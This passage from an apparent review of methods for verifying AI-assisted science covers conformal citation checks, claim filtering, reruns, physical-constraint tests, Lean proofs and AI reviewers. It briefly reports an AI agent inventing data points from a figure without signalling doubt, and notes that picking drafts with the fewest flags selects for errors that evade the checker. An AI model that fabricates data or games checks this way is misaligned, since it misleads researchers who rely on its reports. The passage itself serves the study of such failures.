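The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds however the scores are distributed and however poor the checker is. If a new unsupported citation arose in the same way as the n labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. If it lands in one of the first k places, its score is no higher than the k-th labelled score, and the software flags it. The chance of landing there is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how k was chosen. Ties do not weaken this bound, since the software also flags scores equal to the threshold.

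With 99 labelled errors and α = 0.10, k is 100 × 0.90 = 90. The 90th score is the threshold, and a new unsupported citation has a 90% chance of scoring at or below it.

With α = 0.05 and 19 labelled errors, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in the list. With 18 errors, 19 × 0.95 is 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th score, so the only way to keep the guarantee is to flag everything. In general, the method requires at least 1/α − 1 labelled errors, so a 99% target requires at least 99.

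The n + 1 in the formula matters most for small samples. Goo and colleagues compared the conformal rule with a simple 90% cut-off taken directly from the labelled scores. With 25 labelled errors, the simple cut-off caught 85% of new errors and the conformal rule caught 92%, almost exactly the 24/26 expected from the rank argument. With 200 labelled errors, the two methods differed by half a percentage point.

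### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets, but a group has only one. With 99 labelled errors and a target of 90%, the true catch rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 19 errors and a target of 95%, about one group in seven would get a threshold that catches less than 90% of errors (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14).

The guarantee also sets no limit on false flags, because supported citations play no part in the calculation. A checker that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee at 90% by flagging about 90% of all citations, including supported ones. A better checker can meet the same guarantee with fewer false flags. Because AttrScore tests only whether a source supports the claim citing it, a citation that passes may still back a false conclusion.

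An average over all fields can hide a poor result in one of them. Suppose nine in ten unsupported citations concern the heart and the rest concern the kidneys. A rule that catches 94% of the heart errors and 54% of the kidney errors catches 90% overall. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* by setting a separate threshold for each group of questions. Each group needs its own labelled examples, and small groups get stricter thresholds. They note that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual document without assumptions about the data.

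### When new errors differ from the labelled ones

The step "equally likely to take any place" assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new scores together would not change their joint probabilities. A score's size then gives no clue to which batch it came from. A new topic can break this assumption, since the checker may give higher scores to errors in a vocabulary it handles badly, and a new model can break it by making subtler errors. Keeping whichever of ten drafts gets the fewest flags can also break it, because this selects for errors the checker misses.

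Goo and colleagues tested both the favourable case and an unfavourable one. For calibration they used 1,375 pairs from QASA, a set of questions about research papers, each pairing an answer with a passage from the same paper that did not support it. Such mismatches are easy to spot, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. The researchers then applied the resulting thresholds to the 71 refuted claims from SciFact, where the passage is on the right subject but contradicts the claim. The average score for these claims was 0.50.

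| Target catch rate | Achieved on new QASA mismatches | Achieved on refuted SciFact claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 98% | 61% |

The 37% comes from only 71 claims, so the true rate could be from about 26% to 48%, but even 48% is far below the target. Goo and colleagues consider the refuted claims close to the hardest case and expect real errors to fall between the two columns.

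With the QASA threshold for the 90% target, the software flagged 3.3% of the citations in answers from the set-up modelled on OpenScholar and 6.1% from the one modelled on PaperQA2. In a summary with 200 citations, 6.1% is about 12 flags, or 36 minutes of checking at three minutes each. Catching 90% of the refuted SciFact claims requires raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83, which flags about 46% of citations. Checking those 92 flags would take more than four and a half hours, compared with ten hours for all 200 citations. Supported pairs in SciFact also score 0.83 on average, so a threshold this high flags many good citations.

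Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating before use by labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in question, computing a new threshold from the unsupported ones, and finding the new flag rate. Taken literally, this procedure cannot correct a threshold that is too low. Every flagged citation scored at or below the old threshold, so a threshold computed from flagged citations can't be any higher and would still miss the unsupported citations that scored above the old one. The proof requires a random sample of all unsupported citations, flagged or not.

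Such a sample takes a long time to collect. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 errors means reading about 2,000 citations, which takes about 100 hours. Finding 19 errors, the minimum for a 95% target, means reading about 380 citations, which takes about 19 hours. A group that already audits random samples of its output can reuse those labels. Planting errors is faster, but planted errors may be as easy to spot as the QASA mismatches, which would again make the threshold too low.

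### Removing or weakening doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality uses the same rank argument to edit the answer instead of flagging parts of it. It aims for the stronger result that a share 1 − α of the edited answers contain no false claims.

A model splits an answer into claims and scores each one, for instance by how often it appears in repeated answers to the same question. Suppose an answer about the blood-pressure drug makes five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and people judge the third and fifth to be false. To leave only true claims, the filter has to delete every claim scoring 0.7 or lower, including the true one at 0.6, so the cut-off for this answer is just above 0.7. Mohri and Hashimoto find this cut-off for each of n labelled answers, sort the n values, and use the k-th as the threshold for new answers.

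They tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 answers from each of three question sets and labelling the claims themselves. For biographies, the filter removed roughly half of the claims, and the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%. For general questions and mathematics problems, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims from the general answers and about a tenth from the mathematics answers. When they repeatedly set the threshold on half of the answers and tested it on the rest, the share of answers with no false claim varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

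A standard of no false claims becomes harder to meet as the text gets longer. If each claim in a 40-claim summary has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole summary has only a 45% chance of being free of errors. Raising that to 90% would require each claim to have a 99.7% chance of being true. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser standard that tolerates a set share of false claims, but they found it gained little.

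Part of the loss comes from using one cut-off for every answer and setting it by the highest-scoring false claim. Noh and colleagues instead sort an answer's claims from highest to lowest estimated probability of being true, and keep claims as long as the running product of these probabilities stays above a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the product falls from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first three claims. Calibration sets the threshold, so the guarantee holds even if the estimated probabilities are wrong. They improve the estimates by averaging those of several models, and report that their filter keeps substantially more true claims than earlier filters at the same target.

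Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examined how useful the filtered answers are. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct because it contains nothing false. They also measured how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question. Every question came with a text that contained the answer, so returning nothing was always a failure. At high factuality targets, many of the filtered answers were empty or too vague to be useful.

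They also tested what happens when exchangeability fails. When the threshold was set on claims written by GPT-4, a smaller model's answers could fall below the factuality target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but far fewer answers kept any content. Adding too few left factuality well below the target, and in practice a group would not know the right share.

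The filter can keep more information if it weakens a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a model writes progressively less specific versions of each low-confidence claim, and the software keeps the most specific one that passes the threshold. For example, "The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg" might become "the drug lowered blood pressure". The software deletes the claim only if no version passes. This method suits a literature summary better than a data table, because a statistics script can't use a cell without a number.

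Deletion can also make the remaining text worse. A filter may keep a result but delete the condition attached to it, or delete one step of a calculation and leave the later steps without a basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Abstention

A system can also decline to answer, and a checker can decline to give a verdict. Both kinds of abstention lower the error rate by reducing coverage, the share of items that get an answer or a verdict. An error rate means little unless the coverage is reported with it, since a system that never answers makes no errors.

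Farquhar and colleagues measure this trade-off by ranking questions by confidence and computing accuracy on the most confident share. In their test on short biographies by GPT-4, semantic entropy gave the best accuracy until the system refused the most doubtful 20%, at which point P(True) was slightly better.

Self-consistent errors limit how far refusing to answer can lower the error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, 60 of them with the same wrong answer every time. Refusing the 200 questions with the highest entropy might remove 100 errors, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 12.5% (100 of 800). Refusing 500 might remove all 140 errors that vary, but the 60 self-consistent errors would remain, for an error rate of 12% (60 of 500). The extra 300 refusals withhold 260 correct answers and lower the error rate by only half a percentage point.

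In the table of 200 trials, an empty cell is better than a wrong one if someone fills it in from the report. If nobody does, the analysis loses the trials whose reports were hardest to read, perhaps the older or smaller ones, and the pooled average can be biased as it can when a search misses trials.

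## Recomputing results, testing physical constraints and checking proofs

Software can check a number without comparing texts by recalculating it, testing it against a physical law, or running the same analysis on data with a known answer. These tests are easy to repeat, so a group can run them on every result, but each one exposes only certain kinds of error.

### Rerunning the analysis

The simplest test is to run the analysis again from the raw data and compare the output with the reported numbers. If the blood-pressure group's draft gives a pooled fall of 8.4 mmHg and a fresh run gives 7.9, either the model miscopied or invented the number, or someone changed the table after writing the draft. Rerunning also exposes undocumented steps, such as a correction typed into a spreadsheet by hand. It requires the saved data, code and software versions.

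Rerunning a script repeats any mistake in it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent failed to weight each grid cell by the share of the cell that is land. Its values were within a few per cent of the reference, close enough to pass a visual check. The agent had a description of the data, and its script had even located the cell sizes, but nothing required it to use them.

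A second program, written independently, catches more errors because two programmers seldom make the same mistake, though two copies of one model might. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* that when similar models write a program and its tests, both may have the same faults.

Papers often report related numbers, so software can also check whether the numbers a model extracts agree with each other. Suppose trial 137 had 36 patients on the drug, whose blood pressure fell by 8 mmHg on average, with a standard error of 2 mmHg. The standard deviation is then 2 × √36, or 12 mmHg, but the model entered 2 in the table. The trial report gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 12.1 mmHg. Software that calculates the interval from the table gets a standard error of 2/√36, or 0.33 mmHg, and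 an interval of 7.3 to 8.7 mmHg. If the table also has a column for the reported interval, the software can detect the mismatch without anyone opening the report. This check would not detect that a model had copied every number from the placebo group, because those numbers agree with each other.

### Units, ranges and conservation laws

A dimension check tests whether the two sides of an equation are the same kind of quantity. Rainfall depth times area gives a volume, so an equation that sets it equal to a river's flow in cubic metres per second must be missing a factor of time. Software that stores a unit with each number can also convert millimetres to metres before adding two lengths.

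Dimension checks miss the mistake in trial 137, because standard errors and standard deviations are both in mmHg. They also miss the river basin mistake. A land fraction has no units, so leaving it out doesn't change the units of the result.

A range check flags values outside set limits. Some limits are absolute, such as the rule that a concentration cannot be negative. Others come from experience. If the standard deviations in the other trials run from 8 to 20 mmHg, a value of 2 mmHg is worth checking. Limits based on experience will also flag some real but unusual results, and neither kind catches a wrong but plausible value.

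Conservation laws allow a stricter test, because they relate several numbers to one another. Suppose an agent moves rainfall data to a coarser grid and merges two cells. One covers 100 km² and received 10 mm of rain, and the other covers 50 km² and received 40 mm. The volumes are

$$100\ \text{km}^2 \times 10\ \text{mm} = 1.0\ \text{million m}^3, \qquad 50\ \text{km}^2 \times 40\ \text{mm} = 2.0\ \text{million m}^3$$

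for a total of 3.0 million m³. If the agent simply averages 10 and 40, the merged cell gets 25 mm over 150 km², or 3.75 million m³. That is 25% more water than fell. Weighting by area gives 20 mm and the correct 3.0 million m³. Both answers have the right units and lie in a normal range, so only the balance exposes the mistake. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that converting between grids in this way can corrupt a water budget without causing any error message.

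A balance check would still miss the omitted land fraction if the agent left it out from every term. In each cell, rainfall equals evaporation plus runoff plus the change in stored water. Multiplying all four terms by the same wrong weight leaves the two sides equal, both in each cell and in the sum over cells.

### Controls with a known answer

Running the agent's program on artificial data would expose the missing land fraction. If 1 mm of rain falls everywhere, a coastal cell of 100 km² that is 60% land should contribute 60,000 m³ to the basin, but the faulty program gives 100,000 m³. The total for the whole basin should equal 1 mm times its land area, which anyone can look up.

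Kuznetsov and colleagues also catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their own group ran. In one, the software subtracted a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model) from a climate model's projection and interpreted the difference as climate change. But the difference also included the climate model's bias. A model that runs 1.5°C too warm would show 1.5°C of warming even if nothing changed. The usual method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past. Both data sets were valid and in the same units, and only a review caught the mistake. A control could also have caught it. If the software receives the model's simulation of the past instead of the projection, the result should be zero, but this software would return the bias.

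Controls of this kind expose mistakes in the method, including ones that violate no physical law. They don't expose mistakes that affect only the real data, such as a damaged file. They also require someone to think of a test case whose result the suspected fault would change. For example, artificial rain over a basin with no coastal cells would not have revealed the missing land fraction.

When no simple case has a known answer, a group can compare its result with an independent simulator. A large disagreement means that at least one of the two is wrong, but doesn't show which. Agreement within a loose tolerance is weak evidence. The agent's river-basin figure, for example, would have passed any test that allowed a difference of a few per cent. A simulator that leaves out the same physics as the group's calculation will agree with the wrong answer.

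Some of these mistakes are easier to prevent than to find. When the models in the river-basin test had to use a catalogue of validated tools instead of writing their own code, the share of tasks they solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. The test had only seven tasks, and Kuznetsov and colleagues note that this estimate comes from a single study. Experts also have to build and test each tool beforehand, so a new kind of analysis won't have one.

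### A missing term in fusion software

Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory report an error that automated checks did not catch. Their program TMAP8 simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through reactor materials. They test it against more than 38 cases that have either an exact mathematical solution or published measurements, and they used AI agents to write two more.

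For one of them, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 turned a published model into TMAP8 input. The model describes a ceramic, lithium titanate, that neutrons have damaged. The damage leaves defects that trap tritium. Heating frees the trapped tritium, and it also repairs the defects, a process called annihilation, which frees the tritium they held. If C is the concentration of mobile tritium and C_T that of trapped tritium, the equations are

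$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t} = D\,\nabla^2 C - \frac{\partial C_T}{\partial t}$$

$$\frac{\partial C_T}{\partial t} = \alpha_t \frac{C_{\text{empty}}\,C}{N} - \alpha_r C_T - k\,C_T$$

In the second equation, the first term is tritium entering empty traps, the second is tritium escaping from traps, and the last is tritium released by annihilation. The agent left out the last term, so the program overestimated the trapped tritium and responded wrongly to the repair of defects. The reference paper was ambiguous at this point, and Bhave and colleagues say the agent reproduced an omission in it.

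The equations show why the usual constraints would miss this. Every term in the second equation is in atoms per cubic metre per second, so deleting one leaves the units of the others consistent. The mass balance also holds. Adding the two equations gives

$$\frac{\partial (C + C_T)}{\partial t} = D\,\nabla^2 C$$

whatever the right-hand side of the second equation contains. The total amount of tritium changes only as it diffuses out of the grain, with or without the missing term. Comparing the code with the paper would not have helped either, because the code was faithful to a paper with the same gap. Many software projects also compare each new run with a stored output. The agent helped generate those stored outputs here, and one made with the faulty equations would turn the error into the expected answer.

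Bhave and colleagues write that automated checks alone did not expose the omission, but adversarial human review and extensive testing did. They don't single out one decisive test, but one follows from the physics. Tritium cannot stay in a trap that no longer exists, so if a tester sets the annihilation rate high enough to eliminate every defect, the trapped tritium must disappear too. Without the last term, much of it would remain.

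Comparing the simulation with the measured release of tritium is a weak test of the equations. With the published constants, ordinary escape at 700 K, near the main release peak, empties the traps more than 300 times as fast as annihilation does, so the missing term would barely change the curve there. The team later adjusted eight constants to fit the measurements, which reduced the average error from 23.1% to 9.2%. Adjusting that many constants can also hide a mistake in the equations.

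The other case involved deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin layer of oxide. The team asked an agent, this time running on an OpenAI model, to read the measurements off a published figure. It captured some of the trends, but it ignored some data points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. The team then read the figure by hand. If the invented points had stayed in, the team would have tested its simulation against measurements that nobody made. Plotting the extracted points over the original figure takes a few minutes and would show most such errors. A range check would not show most of them, because invented points can be plausible.

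### The disputed materials of the A-Lab

Laboratories may also use software to determine whether an experiment has succeeded. The A-Lab in Berkeley uses robots to mix and heat powders, and software to identify the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

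The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose angles depend on how its atoms are arranged. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Different structures can give nearly the same pattern, so a close match does not prove that the proposed structure is correct.

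In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked the A-Lab's results compound by compound. The A-Lab had classed 36 products as successes, including two that needed human help, and seven more as partial successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36. In 18, the fit to the data was too poor to support any conclusion. In eight, the software had fitted a structure other than the predicted one. Three compounds were already in the standard database of crystals. The most common fault, found in 24 compounds, was that the predicted structure had different metals at separate, regular positions, while a known material has the same metals mixed at random, and the data did not favour the regular version. They concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials.

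One example is a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted structure should produce an extra peak near 21.1°, which is missing from the measured pattern. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms in the mixture changes almost in a straight line from one oxide to the other. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. The nickel share of the metal atoms is then

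$$\frac{4.2140 - 4.2031}{4.2140 - 4.1718} \approx 0.26$$

which is close to the 25% in the recipe. An ordinary mixture that chemists have studied for years therefore explains the data. In a compound of tin, antimony and lead, the predicted and known structures have almost identical patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays about equally, so powder diffraction alone could not settle the matter.

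The original article now carries a correction, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team upholds the software's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake, which leaves 36 compounds from 57 targets. They say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The article's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

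Leeman and colleagues examined a different set of 36, which excluded the partial successes. They also asked a different question, whether the evidence established a new material, while the correction withdraws that claim and defends most of the identifications. So the software's error rate might be about 10% if an inconclusive result counts as an error, or far higher if the software should also have ruled out known materials.

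The A-Lab looked for evidence that the target compound had formed, but Leeman and colleagues found that it had not ruled out known compounds. They argue that an analysis must also test whether known compounds explain the diffraction pattern equally well. *Dara* (2025) later presented software that tests several hypotheses about what a sample contains. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which covers 240 syntheses, a diffraction specialist checked every automatic result, including by comparing it with alternative fits. *AutoXRD* (2026) tests AI agents on samples whose components are known, and its evaluation software recalculates how well each fit matches the data.

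### Proofs about the physical world

A proof checker can verify the reasoning from assumptions to a conclusion, which is one part of this work. Medvedev and colleagues use Lean for this outside mathematics. An AI agent receives a question in ordinary language, proposes a mathematical model with its assumptions, and writes a proof. Lean's kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, and the agent tries again. Once a proof passes, software extracts its assumptions and conclusions for a person to read. If the person rejects any of them, the agent revises its work.

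One of their questions concerns a box that held 50 balls, each black or white. Someone has drawn ten without putting any back, and all ten were black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. What is the probability that the next ball is black?

The ten draws alone cannot answer this, because they fit any original number of black balls from 10 to 50. If there were 10, the next ball is certainly white, and if there were 50, it is certainly black. The agent has to assume how likely each number was beforehand. It chose a beta-binomial distribution, which treats each box as if someone had filled it by tossing a biased coin 50 times, with a bias that varies from box to box. Two numbers, a and b, describe that variation. For n balls, the fraction of black ones has mean μ = a/(a + b) and variance

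$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\cdot\frac{a+b+n}{a+b+1}$$

With μ = 0.75, n = 50 and a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, this gives a + b = 28.4, so a = 21.3 and b = 7.1. These two numbers act like counts of black and white balls already seen. Drawing ten black balls adds ten to a, so the probability that the next one is black is

$$\frac{a+10}{a+b+10} = \frac{31.3}{38.4} = \frac{313}{384} \approx 0.815$$

Generalising from data always needs an assumption of this kind, because any finite set of observations fits more than one general rule. Lean can check what follows from the probability model, but not whether the model is right.

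Medvedev and colleagues gave this and three other tasks to two agents, one running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. In the table, the Claude agent's figures come first.

| Task | Lines of proof | Lines a person read | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the next ball | 363 and 289 | 23 and 24 | 313/384 from both |
| Number of fish in a lake | 428 and 207 | 97 and 39 | Mean of about 5,875 and 3,388 |
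| When to salt heating water | 329 and 273 | 41 and 27 | Adding it at once is no slower |
| Time for coffee to cool from 90 to 60°C | 115 and 273 | 25 and 16 | About 22 minutes and 30–32 minutes |

Medvedev and colleagues count all eight answers as correct, although the two estimates for the lake differ by more than 2,000 fish. The agents made different assumptions, and each answer follows from the assumptions behind it. The Claude agent's estimate also ranged from about 2,835 to about 17,000 fish, depending on how easily a survey is assumed to detect them. Lean did not certify some of the decimal figures, including the GPT agent's 3,388, because they come from ordinary calculations outside the proof.

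Four textbook-like tasks leave the main questions open. Physicists agree on how a cup of coffee cools, but researchers often dispute which model to use. Medvedev and colleagues did not measure how many planted bad assumptions reviewers would catch, or compare their reviewers with people who checked the same work without Lean. The number of lines is also a poor measure of effort, because the lines that people read contain the scientific judgements and require a reader who knows both the subject and Lean.

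Translation from ordinary language is the weak point, because Lean can't check whether the assumptions match the question. In the ball problem, the standard deviation of 0.1 describes the fraction of black balls in the boxes, but an agent might apply it to the bias of the imaginary coin. Then a + b would be 17.75, and the probability would come out as 0.840 instead of 0.815. Lean would still accept the proof, since every step follows from the assumptions. A person has to notice the single misplaced symbol in the assumptions.

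### Tying the facts in a proof to tool records

A proof can also start from an invented fact. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents a system in which the model cannot write facts into a proof. It has to request them from a tool, such as a program that looks up a cell in a table, and only the software running the tool can add the result to the proof. People can later check the proof against the system's log without running the model again.

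A table cell holds only a value, so the system also needs rules for what the values mean. For example, to prove that Alabama has the highest rate of HIV infection, it needs a rule connecting the row labelled "alabama" and its number to a statement about the state. Ren calls these rules lifts. Someone prepares and checks them once for each table, and the system reuses them for every question about that table. If no rule fits, the proof fails and the system abstains.

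Ren tested the system on 120 questions about single tables. With formal versions of the questions prepared in advance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 120 correctly. With the same tools but no Lean, it answered 114 correctly, and with only the table, 107. Ren also altered some tables to contradict common knowledge, for instance by giving Italy a tiny economy. On 40 questions about these tables, Sonnet with tools but without Lean followed the table in 34 and answered the rest from memory, while the system with Lean followed the table in all 40. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored 40 out of 40 with tools alone, so the advantage of Lean depends on the model.

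In practice, a model has to translate each question into formal terms itself. When Sonnet did so, the system answered 101 of the 120 questions correctly, gave no answer to eight and disagreed with the expected answer on 11. Ren attributes four of these disagreements to wrong translations (3.3% of all questions), five to ambiguous questions and two to errors in the benchmark. With Claude Opus as the translator, wrong translations fell to two (1.7%). The system with Sonnet as translator gave fewer right answers than Sonnet with tools and no Lean, which matched the expected answer 114 times, but each answer the system accepts comes with a record of the facts and rules behind it.

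That record depends on components that users must trust, which Ren lists as the kernel, the rules for each table and the software that runs the tools. An error in a rule can lead the system to certify a false claim. The source table can also be wrong. If the blood-pressure group connected this system to its own table of 200 trials, the tool would accurately report the table's incorrect standard deviation of 2 mmHg for trial 137, and Lean would accept a proof that uses it. Connecting the system to the trial reports would avoid this error, but the reports are prose, and Ren tested the system only on single tables.

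## Using a second model as reviewer

A group can have a second language model review what the first one wrote. The second model can read any draft, including its methods and conclusions, whereas a proof checker needs a formal statement and a rerun needs code. But the second model also makes mistakes, and it adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

### Judges, critics and process reward models

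A judge model scores a finished output and often lists its flaws. Scoring one claim against one passage is a narrow version of this. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a paper that AI agents largely wrote for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Two AI judges and a human reviewer each scored it 4, a borderline acceptance, and criticised its narrow scope. A third AI judge scored it 6, a strong acceptance, and found no significant weaknesses. Each AI judge rated its confidence 5, and the human gave 3.

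In a debate, the critic objects to the draft, the author model replies, and after several rounds a person or another model judges which is right. The exchange can expose a weak argument, but a fluent author model might persuade the judge to reject a sound objection. Developers can also train the two models against each other. Reddy M and Karmakar cite a 2024 study in which models trained to convince a weaker verifier produced reasoning that people found easier to check.

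A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the steps before it. If an analysis converts units wrongly in its second step, a low score on that step shows where to look. A judge that receives only the final answer might approve a correct number that came from faulty reasoning.

### Sci-PRM, a process reward model for science

*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a process reward model for scientific questions that require tools, such as web search or Python libraries for chemistry. To make training data, the researchers had strong models solve questions with known answers in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. Whenever a model called a tool, the software ran the tool and added the real result before the model continued. This produced 17,818 solutions with 86,314 steps in total.

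Software labelled the steps in two stages. It first marked as bad any step whose code crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds, or whose search found nothing. A model then continued the solution several times from each remaining step, and the step counted as good only if enough continuations reached the known answer. During these continuations, another model checked the choice of tool, its inputs and the use of its output.

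These labels record whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is right. A model can recover from a wrong step, or fail after a right one because the rest of the problem is hard. The method also needs questions with known answers, so nobody can apply it directly to new research.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on most of this data and tested it on the rest. The table gives F1 scores for judging steps.

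| Model | Steps with a tool call | Other steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sci-PRM | 0.562 | 0.833 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.534 | 0.829 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.559 | 0.786 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.496 | 0.769 | 0.682 |
| Random guessing | 0.352 | 0.608 | 0.533 |

Sci-PRM slightly outperformed two commercial models. But training raised its scores on both kinds of step by about 0.065, so tool calls remained much harder to judge than the other kind.

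In a test on papers found by web search, Sci-PRM flagged 88% of the invented papers but also 46% of the genuine ones. GPT-5-Mini flagged 87% of the invented papers and 82% of the genuine ones. The database lookup described earlier, which uses a model only for undecided cases, had far lower false positive rates on its own test sets, so a group that can look up references should use that method instead.

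Running a tool call is a more accurate way to check it than predicting whether it was right. On tool calls in questions about molecules, Sci-PRM classified 76% correctly without running them, taking under a second each. Qwen3-VL-8B classified 86% correctly when it could run the code, but each case took nearly five minutes, mostly because of slow external services. Sci-PRM is therefore more useful for ranking many candidate solutions than for checking one final result.

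To rank candidates, software adds up the step scores and subtracts a penalty λ for each step:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t - \lambda T$$

Here f_t is the score of step t, from 0 to 1, and T is the number of steps. A solution with a bad step can still have a higher sum than one without. Four steps scoring 0.9 each add up to 3.6, while five steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 add up to 3.7. The second solution ranks higher unless λ is at least 0.1, even though one of its steps is almost certainly wrong.

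Choosing solutions with Sci-PRM raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on three sets of science questions. A simple majority vote among eight answers gained 3 to 5 points, so Sci-PRM's advantage over voting was only about two points. Training the model with Sci-PRM's scores had a larger effect on questions about molecules, where accuracy reached 54.6%, compared with 40.2% after training with a reward model that scored only final answers. On the other two sets in this comparison, the advantage was 0.9 and 3.7 points.

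### Finding errors in manuscripts

The SPOT benchmark, from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can find real mistakes in long papers. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged in a correction, a retraction or a reply to a critic. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a listed one. It found no duplicated figures, even in four attempts.

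Newer models do much better, at least on mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's reviewing system, PAT, on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%), and PAT found 26 (89.7%). PAT splits a paper into segments and assigns more computation to the difficult ones. Separate agents review each segment with access to the full paper, and a final agent merges their reports and uses web search to catch invented papers or theorems.

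These results are not comparable with o3's 21.1%, because this subset leaves out figures and the grading was more lenient. The papers and their errors were also public before 2026, so some may have been in Gemini's training data. The comparison reports only detection, with no false-alarm rate.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data. They planted 357 errors in copies of the preprints, ranging from small ones, such as a changed decimal, to blatant ones, such as a reversed conclusion from a cited paper. A panel of three models decided whether each review had found each error. The researchers also ran the reviewers on the unaltered papers and assessed whether their complaints were justified.

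Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three developers. It fetches cited papers, tests equations with algebra software and checks numbers with Python. The table compares it with other reviewers by the share of each reviewer's complaints about unaltered papers that were clearly false. This share differs from the false positive rate, which would also require counting everything the reviewer rightly left alone.

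| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False complaints, astrophysics | False complaints, machine learning | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% | $2.41 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% | $1.73 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% | $0.45 |
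| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% | $0.45 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, here running Claude Opus 4.7. The costs come from the astrophysics papers, and the single-model costs are averages over three developers. Skepthical's lead depends on what it is compared with. With a third, medium-length set of instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% and 76.1% of the errors, shares not statistically different from Skepthical's, but 17% and 21% of its complaints were false.

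The figures for false complaints are less certain than those for detection. The models that assessed general complaints often disagreed with one another, and no person checked their verdicts. Complaints about mathematics went through Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical. For detection, one of the researchers checked 132 verdicts on one paper without knowing the panel's decisions, and agreed with 127. In the other five cases, the panel had wrongly credited a reviewer with finding an error.

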